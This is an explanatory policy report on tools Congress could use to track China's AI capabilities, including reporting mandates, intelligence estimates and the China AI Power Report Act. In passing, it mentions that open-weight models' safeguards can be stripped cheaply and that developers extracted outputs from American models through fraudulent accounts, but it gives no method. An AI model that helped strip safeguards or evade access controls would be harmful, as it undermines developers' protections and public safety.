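# How the US Congress could monitor foreign AI capabilities: intelligence reports and government tracking centres

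## What Congress can order and which agencies would answer

The United States Congress writes the law on exports of advanced computer chips, pays for the security of federal networks and debates safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Members' decisions in each area depend partly on how advanced they think China's AI is. A senator who thinks Chinese AI developers are years behind American ones has reason to vote differently on chip sales, or on rules that would slow American developers, than a senator who thinks they are a few weeks behind. Yet as of early December 2026, no federal agency appears to have a standing legal duty to report regularly to Congress on China's AI capabilities.

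The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, counts nearly two dozen provisions on AI in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a selection of them, including a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI and a ban on military use of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. None of the provisions it describes requires a regular assessment of what Chinese models can do. The next intelligence bill has eleven sections on AI, and none of them would order such an assessment either, judging by the summaries in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

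Members of Congress keep trying to fill this gap. In March 2026, With Honor (2026), a group that backs military veterans in politics, listed a proposal to add progress toward artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) to the Pentagon's annual report on China's military. In August, Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced the *China AI Power Report Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) describes a package of four Senate bills from the same month that combined tracking of Chinese AI with tighter export controls.

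Meanwhile, Congress relies on whoever offers an estimate of the gap. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI models. In the foreword, the two chairmen reject the assumption that these models are safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. The report's main evidence is a statement from an American AI developer that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as an American model whose maker had thought it too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen may be right, but this evidence covers only one skill and comes from a competitor of Zhipu. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, ranked the model as the most cyber-capable among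 those that anyone can download, but that ranking does not show how close it is to the American frontier.

### Some terms, and three questions that people run together

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers often measure it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

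Large training runs need specialised chips, which are a main target of export controls, the rules that require a licence to send listed goods or technology to certain countries or users. The Commerce Department keeps the list of controlled goods and technology, which includes advanced chips (entry 3A090) and computers that contain them (entry 4A090). It also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations, including Zhipu, that need a licence to receive American goods.

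The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a company can then adapt the model, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin, and that a user can strip out its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of compute. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's machines, and customers can only send the model requests. A rival can still train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. The committees cite federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American frontier models.

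"How far has China got?" covers at least three questions. One is capability, or what China's models can do now. Another is resources, meaning the chips, electricity, money and engineers China has for building better ones. The last is use, or what the Chinese state, its army and its security services do with AI.

The answers can differ. If the House committees are right that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, a high test score overstates what the developer could have managed alone. The score is then a poor guide to China's resources, which matter in arguments about chip exports. But it is still a good guide to what a hacker could soon do with the model, which matters in arguments about network defence.

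The proposals in Congress also address different questions. According to the advocacy group FDD Action's *H.R. 6275, China AI Power Report Act* (2025), an annual Commerce Department report is meant to keep export controls in step with Chinese progress, so it would cover capability and resources. The U.S. House of Representatives' *China AI Threat Assessment Act* (2025) would require a one-time intelligence estimate, mostly about political bias in Chinese systems and their value for surveillance and foreign influence.

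### Hearings, investigations and reporting requirements

Congress's mildest tool is to question officials and experts, either at a committee hearing or in a closed briefing. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that lawmakers of both parties backed keeping America's lead in AI at a hearing in June 2026. Such sessions are quick, but they don't require anyone to give the committee a written judgment that it can compare with the next year's. A standing briefing partly solves this. The Senate Intelligence Committee holds one every year on space, where the heads of the spy-satellite agency and the Space Force must cover American and foreign capabilities at the highest level of classification. A committee could ask for the same on AI without passing a law.

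Congress would still depend on the executive's goodwill to receive intelligence reports. Banco and Landay (2026) reported in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that lawmakers and their staffs briefly stopped receiving reports from the Director of National Intelligence after the American intervention in Iran in June 2025, and again after the capture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The director's team had accused lawmakers of leaking.

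A committee can also investigate, using subpoenas if necessary. The House inquiry into Chinese models took seven months. The committees requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor), read the companies' internal evaluation records, took classified briefings and held closed roundtables with agencies and researchers. This is a good way to learn which American companies use Chinese models and why, but it is less useful for learning what happens inside Chinese laboratories, because a House committee cannot gather foreign intelligence itself and has no power over Chinese firms. For evidence on capability, the inquiry relied on earlier findings by an American developer and NIST.

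The next step up is a reporting requirement, a provision of law that orders an agency to send Congress a report on a set subject by a set date, once or repeatedly. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) counts more than 3,000 such requirements in the laws of the 2017–2018 Congress. Most specify the report's content, the responsible official, the recipient and the deadline. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, by Representative James Moylan of Guam, would require the Secretary of Commerce to report on China's advanced AI to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee within 180 days, and then yearly for three years.

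Any bill can carry such a clause. Few stand-alone bills pass, so sponsors try to attach the clause to a larger one. They usually choose the yearly defence act, and the 2026 act also included a set of intelligence provisions. Sponsors can also use appropriations acts, which add some leverage. The 2017 act, for example, required the Secretary of State to send Congress a spending plan for certain Central American programmes before committing the money.

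A reporting requirement binds an agency if it is in a statute, as Marchsteiner (2021) explains in *How Are Reporting Requirements Submitted to Congress?* A requirement in a committee report, the explanatory document that goes with a bill, has no legal force unless a statute incorporates it, though agencies often comply to stay on good terms with the committee. The Senate's intelligence bill for 2027 has examples of both. If enacted, section 709 would require the Director of National Intelligence to analyse the risks of an AI export at least 90 days before Commerce grants the licence. The committee also requests a report on how well American intelligence follows China's plans for the space around the Moon, but the director could lawfully ignore this request because it appears only in the committee's comments.

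Section 709 is one of a stronger type of provision that ties an action to a prior report. The committee wrote that it knew of no formal mechanism for giving the President and Congress a full security assessment before a consequential AI export. Its proposed mechanism would provide little information about how good Chinese AI is, however, because the director would assess the buying country's export controls, its dealings with China, and the damage if the technology were passed on.

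When no action depends on a report, an agency faces little consequence for submitting a late or thin one, and Congress may not even notice. The Congressional Research Service found no complete inventory of the reports agencies owe or have delivered, and some deadlines are too vague to tell whether an agency has missed them. According to Marchsteiner, the offices that log incoming reports keep no copies, so it can be easier to confirm that a report arrived than to find it. A 2022 law has improved this by requiring agencies to also send many, though not all, of these reports to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *About Congressionally Mandated Reports* collection. Old requirements also accumulate, and section 616 of the intelligence bill would repeal some of them as outdated or duplicative.

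### A National Intelligence Estimate

Congress can also order a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the formal joint judgment of the US intelligence community, the 18 agencies that the Director of National Intelligence coordinates. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts under the director, is responsible for NIEs. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)* puts the council's size at about 18 people.

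The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes the steps. The council circulates terms of reference, which set out the main issues and say who will draft. One or more analysts write a draft. Senior officials from all the agencies then review it together, often at length, and the agency heads and the director consider the result. An agency that disagrees can put its own view in the text or in a footnote. The CIA stresses that policymakers take no part in the analysis and that any agency may dissent from any part of an estimate. Analysts also attach levels of confidence to their judgments. The finished estimate goes to the President, senior policymakers and the two congressional intelligence committees. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* notes that the process normally takes several months and can take more than a year. The agencies wrote the 2002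 estimate on Iraq's weapons for Congress in about four weeks, and important parts of it were wrong.

A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) forces the agencies to settle or record their differences, which an ordinary report from one department does not. It is most useful when the evidence is secret, and may add nothing on a subject that outsiders can study just as well. An NIE could therefore contribute a good deal on how China's security services use AI, and perhaps less on the capabilities of a model that any laboratory can download. Some insiders doubt the format altogether. John McLaughlin, who ran the estimates process as deputy director of central intelligence, told the 9/11 Commission's staff that negotiation waters down the judgments.

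A more awkward limit for AI is that an NIE describes foreign developments without directly comparing them with American capabilities, so it can't measure the gap between the two. Congress met this problem before the Gulf War. In late 1990, intelligence assessments (not an NIE) predicted that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, voted against the war largely on that basis, but the ground fighting ended within days. A former staff member of the Senate Intelligence Committee said the committee had never received information on American strengths, such as stealth aircraft. Private companies now hold much of the information on American AI, so if an estimate covered only China, members would have to find the American information themselves.

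Congress can require an NIE by law, as it did on Iran in the defence act for 2007. It also asked for an unclassified summary, and in December 2007 the director released the main judgments. The intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and with moderate-to-high confidence that it was at least keeping the option open. Many people thought the release unhelpful during diplomacy, and a later defence act asked for reports every two years instead of another estimate. Around the same time, the Bush administration objected to a bill that would have required an NIE on climate change, arguing that topics should be chosen through cooperation rather than set by law. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped the requirement after the director said that an assessment was already under way.

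An order from Congress would go to a weakened council. The CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with it in 2025 and had resumed on some of them by November 2026, according to Banco and Landay. The Jerusalem Post's *US officials say intelligence sharing fractured during Trump's second term*, a fuller copy of their story, quotes a CIA spokesperson's reply that the agency "participates fully". Three weeks later, Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA* (2026) still described the CIA as reluctant to lend the council staff. DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio in October 2026. An NIE counts as the director's official position, so the official who signs one on AI would now also be making AI policy, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that policymakers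 stay out of the analysis.

### A new office, and the agencies it would depend on

The most forceful thing Congress can do is create an office by statute, with a permanent task, staff and money. The Senate's intelligence bill would do this on a small scale by placing a counterintelligence office inside the Commerce Department. An office outlasts any one report, and its staff can build up methods and compare one year with the next. It is less permanent than it looks, since the same bill would abolish several offices that earlier laws set up. And an office without power to compel information knows only what other agencies and companies choose to pass on. What each of them could pass on about Chinese AI differs a great deal:

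| Body | What it can learn | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | Plans and decisions, from human sources | Technical detail that its sources do not understand |
| National Security Agency | Messages and data, from intercepted communications and systems | Work on networks it cannot enter |
| National Reconnaissance Office and National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Data centres and power plants, from satellite images | Which chips are inside and what they run |
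| Commerce: Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST | Skills and weaknesses of models, from its own tests | Models that Chinese developers keep to themselves |
| Commerce: Bureau of Industry and Security | Who wants to buy controlled chips, from licence applications | Smuggled chips and chips made in China |
| State Department | Chinese policy and allied governments' views, from embassies | Technical performance |
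| Defense Department | Military uses of AI, through its Defense Intelligence Agency | Civilian research without a visible military link |
| Energy Department | What a given machine or model could do for weapons science, from experts at its national laboratories | Activity that leaves no technical data to examine |

No row covers capability, resources and use together. The Commerce Department, which the annual-report proposals would put in charge, holds the test results and licence files but depends on other agencies for nearly all its information about secret programmes. The Director of National Intelligence can draw on agencies that collect abroad, but those agencies have no licensing system and no laboratory like CAISI whose main business is testing models for the public record.

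### Public text and classified annex

Most proposals for reports would have the agency submit an unclassified text, to which it may add a classified annex for anything that would expose sources and methods. The public text lets every member of Congress and outside experts check the reasoning, but the evidence that would settle a dispute is often in the annex. A public summary can also mislead by leaving out qualifications, a concern the Congressional Research Service raises about unclassified versions of estimates.

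Which committees receive a report matters as much as its contents. NIEs go to the House and Senate intelligence committees, and only occasionally to others. Moylan's amendment would send its report to House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, the committees that handle export controls. The members who write chip export laws therefore do not routinely see the intelligence, unless a bill names both sets of committees as recipients.

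The yearly intelligence bill has its own classified annex, separate from any annex to an agency's report. It contains the secret budget table, which the bill incorporates by reference, so the table has the force of law even though the public cannot read it. The appropriations committees and the President receive the annex, and any senator may review it under the Senate's rules. Congress could use it to fund work on Chinese AI without leaving a public trace. Debate on the annex can be limited. In May 2026, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee ruled two amendments to it by Senator Ron Wyden out of order for missing a deadline, and the committee upheld the ruling by nine votes to eight.

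## The China AI Power Report Act

The China AI Power Report Act is the most detailed proposal so far for regular reports to Congress on Chinese AI. It would require the Commerce Department to report every year on China's chips, models, data centres and robots, the money and research behind them, and whether American export controls are working. The bill has House and Senate versions, and neither had become law by early December 2026.

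### A popular bill without a floor vote

James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate, introduced H.R. 6275 on 21 November 2025 with Eugene Vindman, a Virginia Democrat, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican. The tracking service BillTrack50 lists eight sponsors, four from each party. FDD Action's *Support AI Overwatch Act, Other Key National Security Bills at HFAC Markup* (2026) urged members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to support the bill on 21 January 2026. The committee approved it that day by 47 votes to 0, according to IANS. The full House does not appear to have voted on it since.

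In June 2026 Moylan tried to attach the text to the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027. The amendment, dated 17 June, refers to "Rules Committee Print 119–33", which the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026) identifies as the text of that bill. The Rules Committee controls which amendments the House may debate. Members had filed more than 1,300, and the committee's rule for the July debate allowed only those on its list. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* shows about 320 amendments, none of them Moylan's, so the proposal never came to a vote.

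The committee's reasons are unclear. Brian Mast, the chairman of House Foreign Affairs, and 36 other members from both parties had filed an amendment to require licences for exports of certain chips, and that is also missing from the list. Perhaps the Rules Committee wanted to keep export controls out of a defence bill. The House did accept a narrower proposal from Representative Harrigan of North Carolina to make tracking Chinese AI a priority for the Pentagon's AI office. The Cloakroom's summary of it doesn't mention a report to Congress.

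Senators Husted and Warner introduced their version, S. 5382, on 7 August. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *China AI Power Report Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action after that.

The House bill has cleared one committee, but the Senate bill has apparently cleared none. Unless their provisions become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both bills will lapse and the sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress. Their best remaining chance this year is probably the final defence act, because the negotiators who merge the two chambers' versions can add provisions. In mid-October the negotiators still had to merge a text from the full House with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two texts.

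### Sixteen assessments

Commerce would have to submit four reports, the first within 180 days of the bill becoming law and the other three at yearly intervals after that. If the President signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the first report would be due in June 2027 and the last in mid-2030. The main text of each report would be public, with an optional classified annex.

The Secretary of Commerce would have to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the White House science office. The Secretary could also consult companies, national laboratories, universities and "relevant media outlets". The bill provides no extra money for the work and no power to demand information from companies.

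Five of the 16 assessments cover chips and the factories, machines and software used to design and make them. Commerce would describe the processing power, memory, energy efficiency and cost of AI chips from designers such as Huawei and Cambricon, and state how many they made in the past year and how many they will probably make in the next. It would give the monthly capacity and yield (the share of chips that work) of factories run by companies such as the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation. It would assess memory chips in a similar way. Commerce would also survey China's chip-design software and its makers of chipmaking equipment in 14 categories, including the foreign lasers and optical systems inside the machines.

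These five items fill about eleven pages of the Senate bill, compared with three or four for the item on AI models, so much of the report would be an industrial survey. That fits its purpose, because export controls act mainly on chips and machines. A non-binding opening section of the House bill says such controls must be "dynamic and adaptive".

The sixth assessment would cover the Chinese models that Commerce considers most relevant to American security. The department would have to supply 14 pieces of information about each model, including its number of parameters, its total training compute in floating-point operations and its scores on standard tests. It would also evaluate the model's skill at cyberattacks, its knowledge of biology and viruses, and its "ability to substantially automate or accelerate artificial intelligence research", and compare the model with the best American ones.

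That last ability deserves more prominence than a sub-paragraph. If Chinese models began to do much of their developers' research, past trends would be a poor guide to how fast China could close the gap.

Commerce would also have to find out which chips trained each model, where those chips are and how the developer got them. It would report how the Chinese army uses the model, what part it plays in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and how closely its answers follow Communist Party propaganda.

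One assessment would cover total compute, including the chips, servers and data centres of the five Chinese organisations with the most compute. Two would cover research and money, including combined national, provincial and municipal investment in AI. Another two would cover humanoid robots and AI applications.

Two more cover Chinese regulation and China's influence on international technical standards. They include an analysis of how the Party tries to "reduce strategic surprise", for example by making developers disclose information or hand models to the state. Commerce would also have to describe Chinese efforts to prevent a loss of control over autonomous AI systems.

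The remaining three assessments cover gaps in the export controls. Commerce would estimate how much Chinese companies use foreign chips remotely, through cloud services and data centres abroad. It would also estimate how many controlled American chips smugglers and middlemen have diverted to China, by what routes, and what share of China's compute those chips supply. Finally, it would assess how well the controls work, identify loopholes and recommend changes.

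Throughout the report, Commerce must present Chinese figures alongside those for the United States and its partners "where applicable". This is one of the best things in the bill, because a National Intelligence Estimate lacks such a comparison. The comparison will be easier to make for chips than for models, because American developers often keep the size and training compute of their best models secret, and the bill would not oblige them to tell Commerce.

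### How the Senate changed the House text

Moylan's amendment repeats the House bill without its opening statement. The Senate bill keeps the same 16 assessments but changes who writes the report, who receives it and what the public sees.

In the House version, Commerce writes the report and only consults the State Department, while the Senate version makes the two secretaries jointly responsible. State's embassies would probably help the report cover Chinese regulation and standards, but needing a second department to agree to the text could delay it.

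The House bill would send the report to House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. The Senate bill adds Senate Foreign Relations, both chambers' commerce committees and both intelligence committees, so the members who write chip export laws and those who see the intelligence would read the same report. Neither version includes the armed services committees, which is odd because the report has to cover the Chinese army's use of AI.

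The Senate bill also requires a classified and an unclassified briefing within 90 days of the report, where members can ask what evidence supports its figures. Under the House text, the committees would have to arrange such briefings themselves.

Under another Senate clause, the secretaries must use existing assessments, including intelligence products, "to the maximum extent practicable". Some overlap already exists. According to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China's AI capabilities* (2026), Congress gave NIST $10 million for fiscal year 2026 to evaluate China's frontier models and estimate the gap with American ones, and a draft House spending bill would order a separate report from the State Department. However, the Senate drafters dropped the word "leading" from several of the chip assessments, so their version, read literally, covers every Chinese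 designer of AI chips, including firms too small to matter.

The most delicate change concerns secrecy. Both versions require the public part of the report to state how many AI chips China's leading producers made in the past year, how many China will probably make in the next year and in which factories, and how far Chinese AI technology has spread abroad, including to the United States. The House bill makes no exception, but the Senate bill makes this requirement subject to the protection of classified information and of sources and methods.

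The House rule could create a problem for Commerce if the best estimate of Huawei's output came from a spy inside the company, because publishing it might help China find the spy. But the Senate exception is so broad that Commerce could leave the numbers out. A better rule would let Commerce publish a range wide enough to hide the source.

Neither version requires a public finding about how capable Chinese models are. Commerce could put its whole estimate of the gap in the classified annex, where outside researchers could not check it. Even the third public item is difficult to report, since the House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

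### What Commerce could find out

Any sorting of the 16 assessments by difficulty is rough, because a satellite image or a defector can suddenly make a hard question easy. As things stand, it might look like this:

| Subject | Public data or the government's own tests | Secret collection or company records | Perhaps unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and factories (items 1–5) | Specifications of chips on sale | Monthly capacity and equipment of each factory | Exact yield at each factory |
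| Models (item 6) | Size, test scores and political bias of open-weight models | Secret training runs; use by the army and security services | Total tokens processed worldwide |
| Total compute (item 9) | Location and rough power supply of large data centres | Number and type of chips inside them | Exact national total |
| Research and money (items 7–8) | Papers, patents and announced funds | Theft of trade secrets; undisclosed subsidies | Sum of all municipal investment |
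| Robots and applications (items 10–11) | Prices, components and demonstrated tasks | Military use; what companies do with users' data | Complete count of robots in use, by sector |
| Regulation and standards (items 12–13) | Laws and proposals to standards bodies | What developers tell the state in private | The Party's unstated goals |
| Leaks and controls (items 14–16) | Court cases about smuggling | Smuggling routes; the real customers behind cloud accounts | What China would have built without the controls |

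Token counts are the clearest example of a question that nobody can answer. A token is a short fragment of text that a model reads or writes. For each important Chinese model, Commerce would have to report how many tokens it processes worldwide, on which companies' hardware, and what share this is of all the tokens that AI models process. A Chinese developer can count the tokens processed on its own servers but has little reason to share the number. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on private machines that send no usage data to anyone. Calculating the share would also require figures from American companies, because it depends on the world total.

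Yields, by contrast, are known to the factories that measure them, but they are trade secrets and change as engineers improve the process. They also matter much more than token counts. If 40% of a factory's chips work instead of 20%, the same amount of silicon produces twice as many usable chips. A bad guess about yield would therefore distort the production figure that Commerce has to publish, whichever outside method it used to estimate chip output.

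An honest report would contain many ranges and some blanks, which the bill allows. But the bill doesn't require Commerce to state its confidence in a figure or to record dissent, as intelligence agencies do in a National Intelligence Estimate. Without such labels, a member of Congress could give a guess about yields the same weight as a test score that government scientists measured themselves. Adding one sentence to the bill to require these labels would fix this.

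Readers could partly check the accuracy of the chip figures. Each report must include the past year's production and a projection for the next, so from the second report onwards, readers could compare Commerce's projection with its later figure for the same period. The check is weak because Commerce would produce both numbers, but it would expose a large forecasting error. Readers could not check the model assessments this way, because Commerce would not have to predict what Chinese models will be able to do a year later.

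### Is a yearly report from Commerce the right design?

FDD Action argues that without regular, comprehensive reporting, policymakers have to make consequential decisions about export controls with inadequate information. It also expects the report to give Congress and the executive branch a common understanding of where China stands. The second argument seems stronger. Officials can already commission whatever analysis they want, but members of Congress quote competing estimates from companies, advocates and agencies, and a common set of figures would at least narrow their disagreements.

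The bill seems to have drawn no detailed published criticism. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (April 2026) anticipated objections from the White House and industry to a set of export-control bills, but those bills would restrict sales, which a report would not. The bill's text still has some obvious weaknesses.

An annual report is too slow to keep up with AI models. If Commerce stopped collecting data two months before each deadline so that other agencies could check the draft, a model released just after the cut-off would not appear in a report for 14 months. By then its developer would probably have replaced it. The Senate's briefing could bring members up to date, but only once a year.

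A yearly report is about right for factories, which take years to build and equip. Congress could keep the yearly survey for industry and also require a short notice, due within perhaps 30 days, whenever government testers find that a Chinese model has reached a set level of skill in cyberattacks, biology or automated AI research. The notices would depend on quick testing and would miss models that Chinese developers do not release.

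The report would also be very long. For chipmaking equipment alone, Commerce would have to give annual output, minimum feature size, throughput and defect rate for 14 classes of machine, which makes 56 figures even without a breakdown by manufacturer. If it chose ten models, their assessments would add 140 entries. The bill gives priority to the chips and machines critical to the most advanced AI, and to anything that could enable advanced models, including items "not yet deployed or publicly disclosed", but these cover most of the list. It also doesn't require a summary for members who won't read the full report.

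A long list of required items makes it harder for a department to submit a few vague pages or skip an embarrassing subject, and a fixed set of figures lets readers compare one year with the next. But compiling the report would take staff time, presumably including that of some of the people who handle export licences and pursue smugglers. Another bill in the Husted–Warner package would let Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security employ up to 25 specialists from outside the civil service at a time. The bureau could assign some of them to the report, though they would not be reserved for it. Dropping token counts and robot prices from the list would probably help more.

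In the sixteenth assessment, Commerce would judge export controls that it runs itself. Its Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules, issues the licences and investigates violations. If the department found that smuggled chips supplied a large part of China's compute, it would be reporting its own failure. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June, Feith (2026) described episodes in which American AI technology had reached China, and called for tighter enforcement and robust oversight.

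The administration's policy adds to the problem. As of April, the administration had held back on significant new curbs while House members of both parties pressed for them, according to Bloomberg Law. A Commerce Secretary serving a President reluctant to tighten controls has a reason to conclude that the existing ones work well enough. A bureau that wants more staff, however, has a reason to emphasize smuggling, and Congress would have trouble telling which bias had shaped the report.

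Adding the State Department as co-author does little about this, since it belongs to the same administration and helps review licence applications. Congress could instead have Commerce supply the data and congressional auditors judge the controls. The House did something similar in the defence bill, where one amendment would have the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, assess the Pentagon's reliance on Chinese materials in munitions and electronics. The same office could assess the chip controls if the law gave it access to the licence files and the classified annex. It would still have to estimate what China would have built without the controls, but it would not be judging its own decisions.

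## One-time assessments of Chinese AI

Congress can also get a single assessment of Chinese AI instead of a series. Members have tried this in three ways since December 2025: a bill for a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a direction to the State Department from the House Appropriations Committee, and an investigation by two House committees. So far, only the investigation has produced a report.

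### An intelligence estimate on bias and influence

Eugene Vindman, a sponsor of the China AI Power Report Act, introduced the China AI Threat Assessment Act (H.R. 6909) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 18 December 2025, with August Pfluger, a Texas Republican. The bill would give the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to submit a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on AI systems that organisations in China develop or deploy.

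The bill went to the House Intelligence Committee and appears to have stayed there. Its sponsors' best chance of passing it would be to add it to the committee's annual intelligence bill. But when announcing its latest bill in July, the House Intelligence Committee (2026) emphasised American agencies' own use of AI, with more money for access to frontier models and a chief AI officer for the intelligence community.

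One of the estimate's five required parts would evaluate whether commercial Chinese systems have built-in bias, including "targeting or discriminatory logic" based on ethnicity, religion, political views or nationality. Secret intelligence would add little to this evaluation for open-weight models, because any researcher can give such a model the same request about people of different nationalities and compare the answers.

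The agencies would also analyse the systems' training data, architectures (the models' internal designs) and intended uses. This is the closest the bill comes to assessing capability, but it covers how Chinese developers build their systems more than how well the systems work. It may still be the most valuable part. An open-weight model's published files show its architecture but usually not its training data. If the agencies could work out how much of that data came from American models, they would help settle how far Chinese progress depends on distillation.

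The third part covers the potential use of Chinese AI against the United States and its allies for influence operations, surveillance or manipulation of information. The agencies have an advantage here, since no public test can show what a Chinese security service plans to do with a model. The fourth covers the risks that the worldwide spread of these systems poses to "democratic norms, civil liberties, and military decision-making". These are very different subjects, and the first two require political judgment at least as much as intelligence. The last part is a set of recommendations.

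None of the five parts requires the agencies to say how good the best Chinese models are, how much compute their developers have, or whether the models speed up AI research. A member of Congress deciding how to vote on chip exports would learn little from them. The five parts are a minimum, so the director could add a chapter on capability, but analysts with a 180-day deadline would probably concentrate on what the law lists.

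The bill's broad definition of AI makes the estimate harder to produce. It covers "any system, algorithm, software, or model" that performs tasks requiring human-like cognition, such as prediction and the control of physical or digital systems. Read literally, that could include a weather-forecasting model, a lift controller or the software in a robot vacuum cleaner. The estimate would also cover systems that Chinese organisations use but did not develop, so it could include an American program running in a Shanghai office.

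The director would have to narrow the subject before anyone could start drafting, and Congress might not like the result. A proposal for State Department assessments, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, instead uses the definition of AI in a 2020 law on AI research. That definition is also broad, but agencies already work with it. Naming the kinds of system that matter, such as general-purpose models above a certain level of performance, would be better for an estimate.

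A more serious problem is that the bill would have the agencies recommend how they and American allies should "monitor, assess, and counter" malign uses of Chinese AI. Estimates normally describe a situation and its likely development, and leave the response to policymakers. An analyst who has recommended a policy has a reason to read later evidence in its favour. The agencies can reasonably advise on monitoring, since they know what they can't see, but advice on countering is policy, and the director who would sign it already runs the White House's AI policy. Congress could avoid much of the problem by asking for the recommendations in a separate document.

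The bill also has no provision for a public version. It requires the director to submit the estimate "to Congress", without naming committees or requesting an unclassified summary, as Congress did for its Iran estimate. The director must coordinate with the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, but CAISI has no required role because it is outside the intelligence community. The deadline is tight for a subject this broad but seems reasonable, since it is far longer than the few weeks the agencies took to write their flawed 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons.

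### A State Department report on AI that improves itself

The House Appropriations Committee wants the State Department to assess capabilities much closer to the frontier, including China's progress towards "autonomous research capability" and systems that "self-improve performance without human intervention", The Star reported. The department would use independent, publicly available benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and compare Chinese systems with American ones over the same period. It would also name the Chinese companies that are "specific AI leaders" and compare the two countries' approaches to safety, ethics and security risks.

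Public benchmarks let outside researchers repeat the measurement, which they could never do with an intelligence source. However, developers can train on published test questions, and testers can only run the models they can get. Benchmarks also measure what a model can do on a test rather than what a company lets it do. To find out how much research a Chinese laboratory has handed over to AI, the department would need information that no benchmark provides, such as how many experiments AI agents run there and how much compute those agents get.

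The words "without human intervention" could also lead the department to miss the development that matters most. Suppose AI agents let a Chinese laboratory do in one month what used to take four, while a few dozen people still choose the experiments. The department could truthfully report that no Chinese system improves itself without human intervention, even though progress had become four times as fast. A better question is how much AI speeds up research, with full automation as the extreme case.

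The State Department is an odd choice to measure any of this because it has no laboratory for testing models and has recently lost staff. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs* (2026) describes a 2025 reorganisation that removed 1,680 positions, about nine in ten in the civil service. State would probably depend on CAISI for the technical work, since Congress has already funded CAISI's parent agency to estimate the gap between Chinese and American models.

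The choice makes more sense because, in the same text, the committee plans to fund an initiative on "verification approaches for potential international agreements" about advanced AI. Diplomats negotiating limits on self-improving AI would need to know which Chinese companies are close to building it and what each government thinks the dangers are. The State Department's embassies could help them find out both.

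The legal force of the direction depends on which document contains it. The Star described the text as a draft bill unveiled on a Tuesday, but the House Appropriations Committee had released the bill on Wednesday 22 April (*Committee Releases FY27 National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Bill*, 2026). The full committee approved it by 35 votes to 27 the following Tuesday, 28 April (*Committee Approves FY27 National Security, Department of State Appropriations Act*, 2026). The announcement of that vote links to the bill and to a separate explanatory report.

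The direction is therefore probably in the committee's report, which the printed bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8595* (2026), identifies as House Report 119–631. The style also suggests this, since the text calls American leadership in AI "a critical pillar of national security and economic prosperity", and spending bills rarely include that kind of argument.

If so, the direction does not bind the State Department by itself. It could carry more weight once House and Senate negotiators issue a joint explanatory statement with the final act. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *National Security, Department of State, and Related Programs Appropriations Act, 2026* shows that for fiscal year 2026 the negotiators told agencies to comply with the House report's directives and reporting requirements unless the statement directed otherwise.

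The House passed the bill on 15 July by 217 votes to 209, according to the House Appropriations Committee. By mid-October the Senate still had to take up the House bill or produce its own, and a stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December, the Congressional Research Service reported. The 180 days would run from the day the bill becomes law, so if that happened when the stopgap expires, the report would be due in early June 2027. Another stopgap would probably delay the report, because such laws mostly continue the previous year's spending on the same terms.

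### The House investigates for itself

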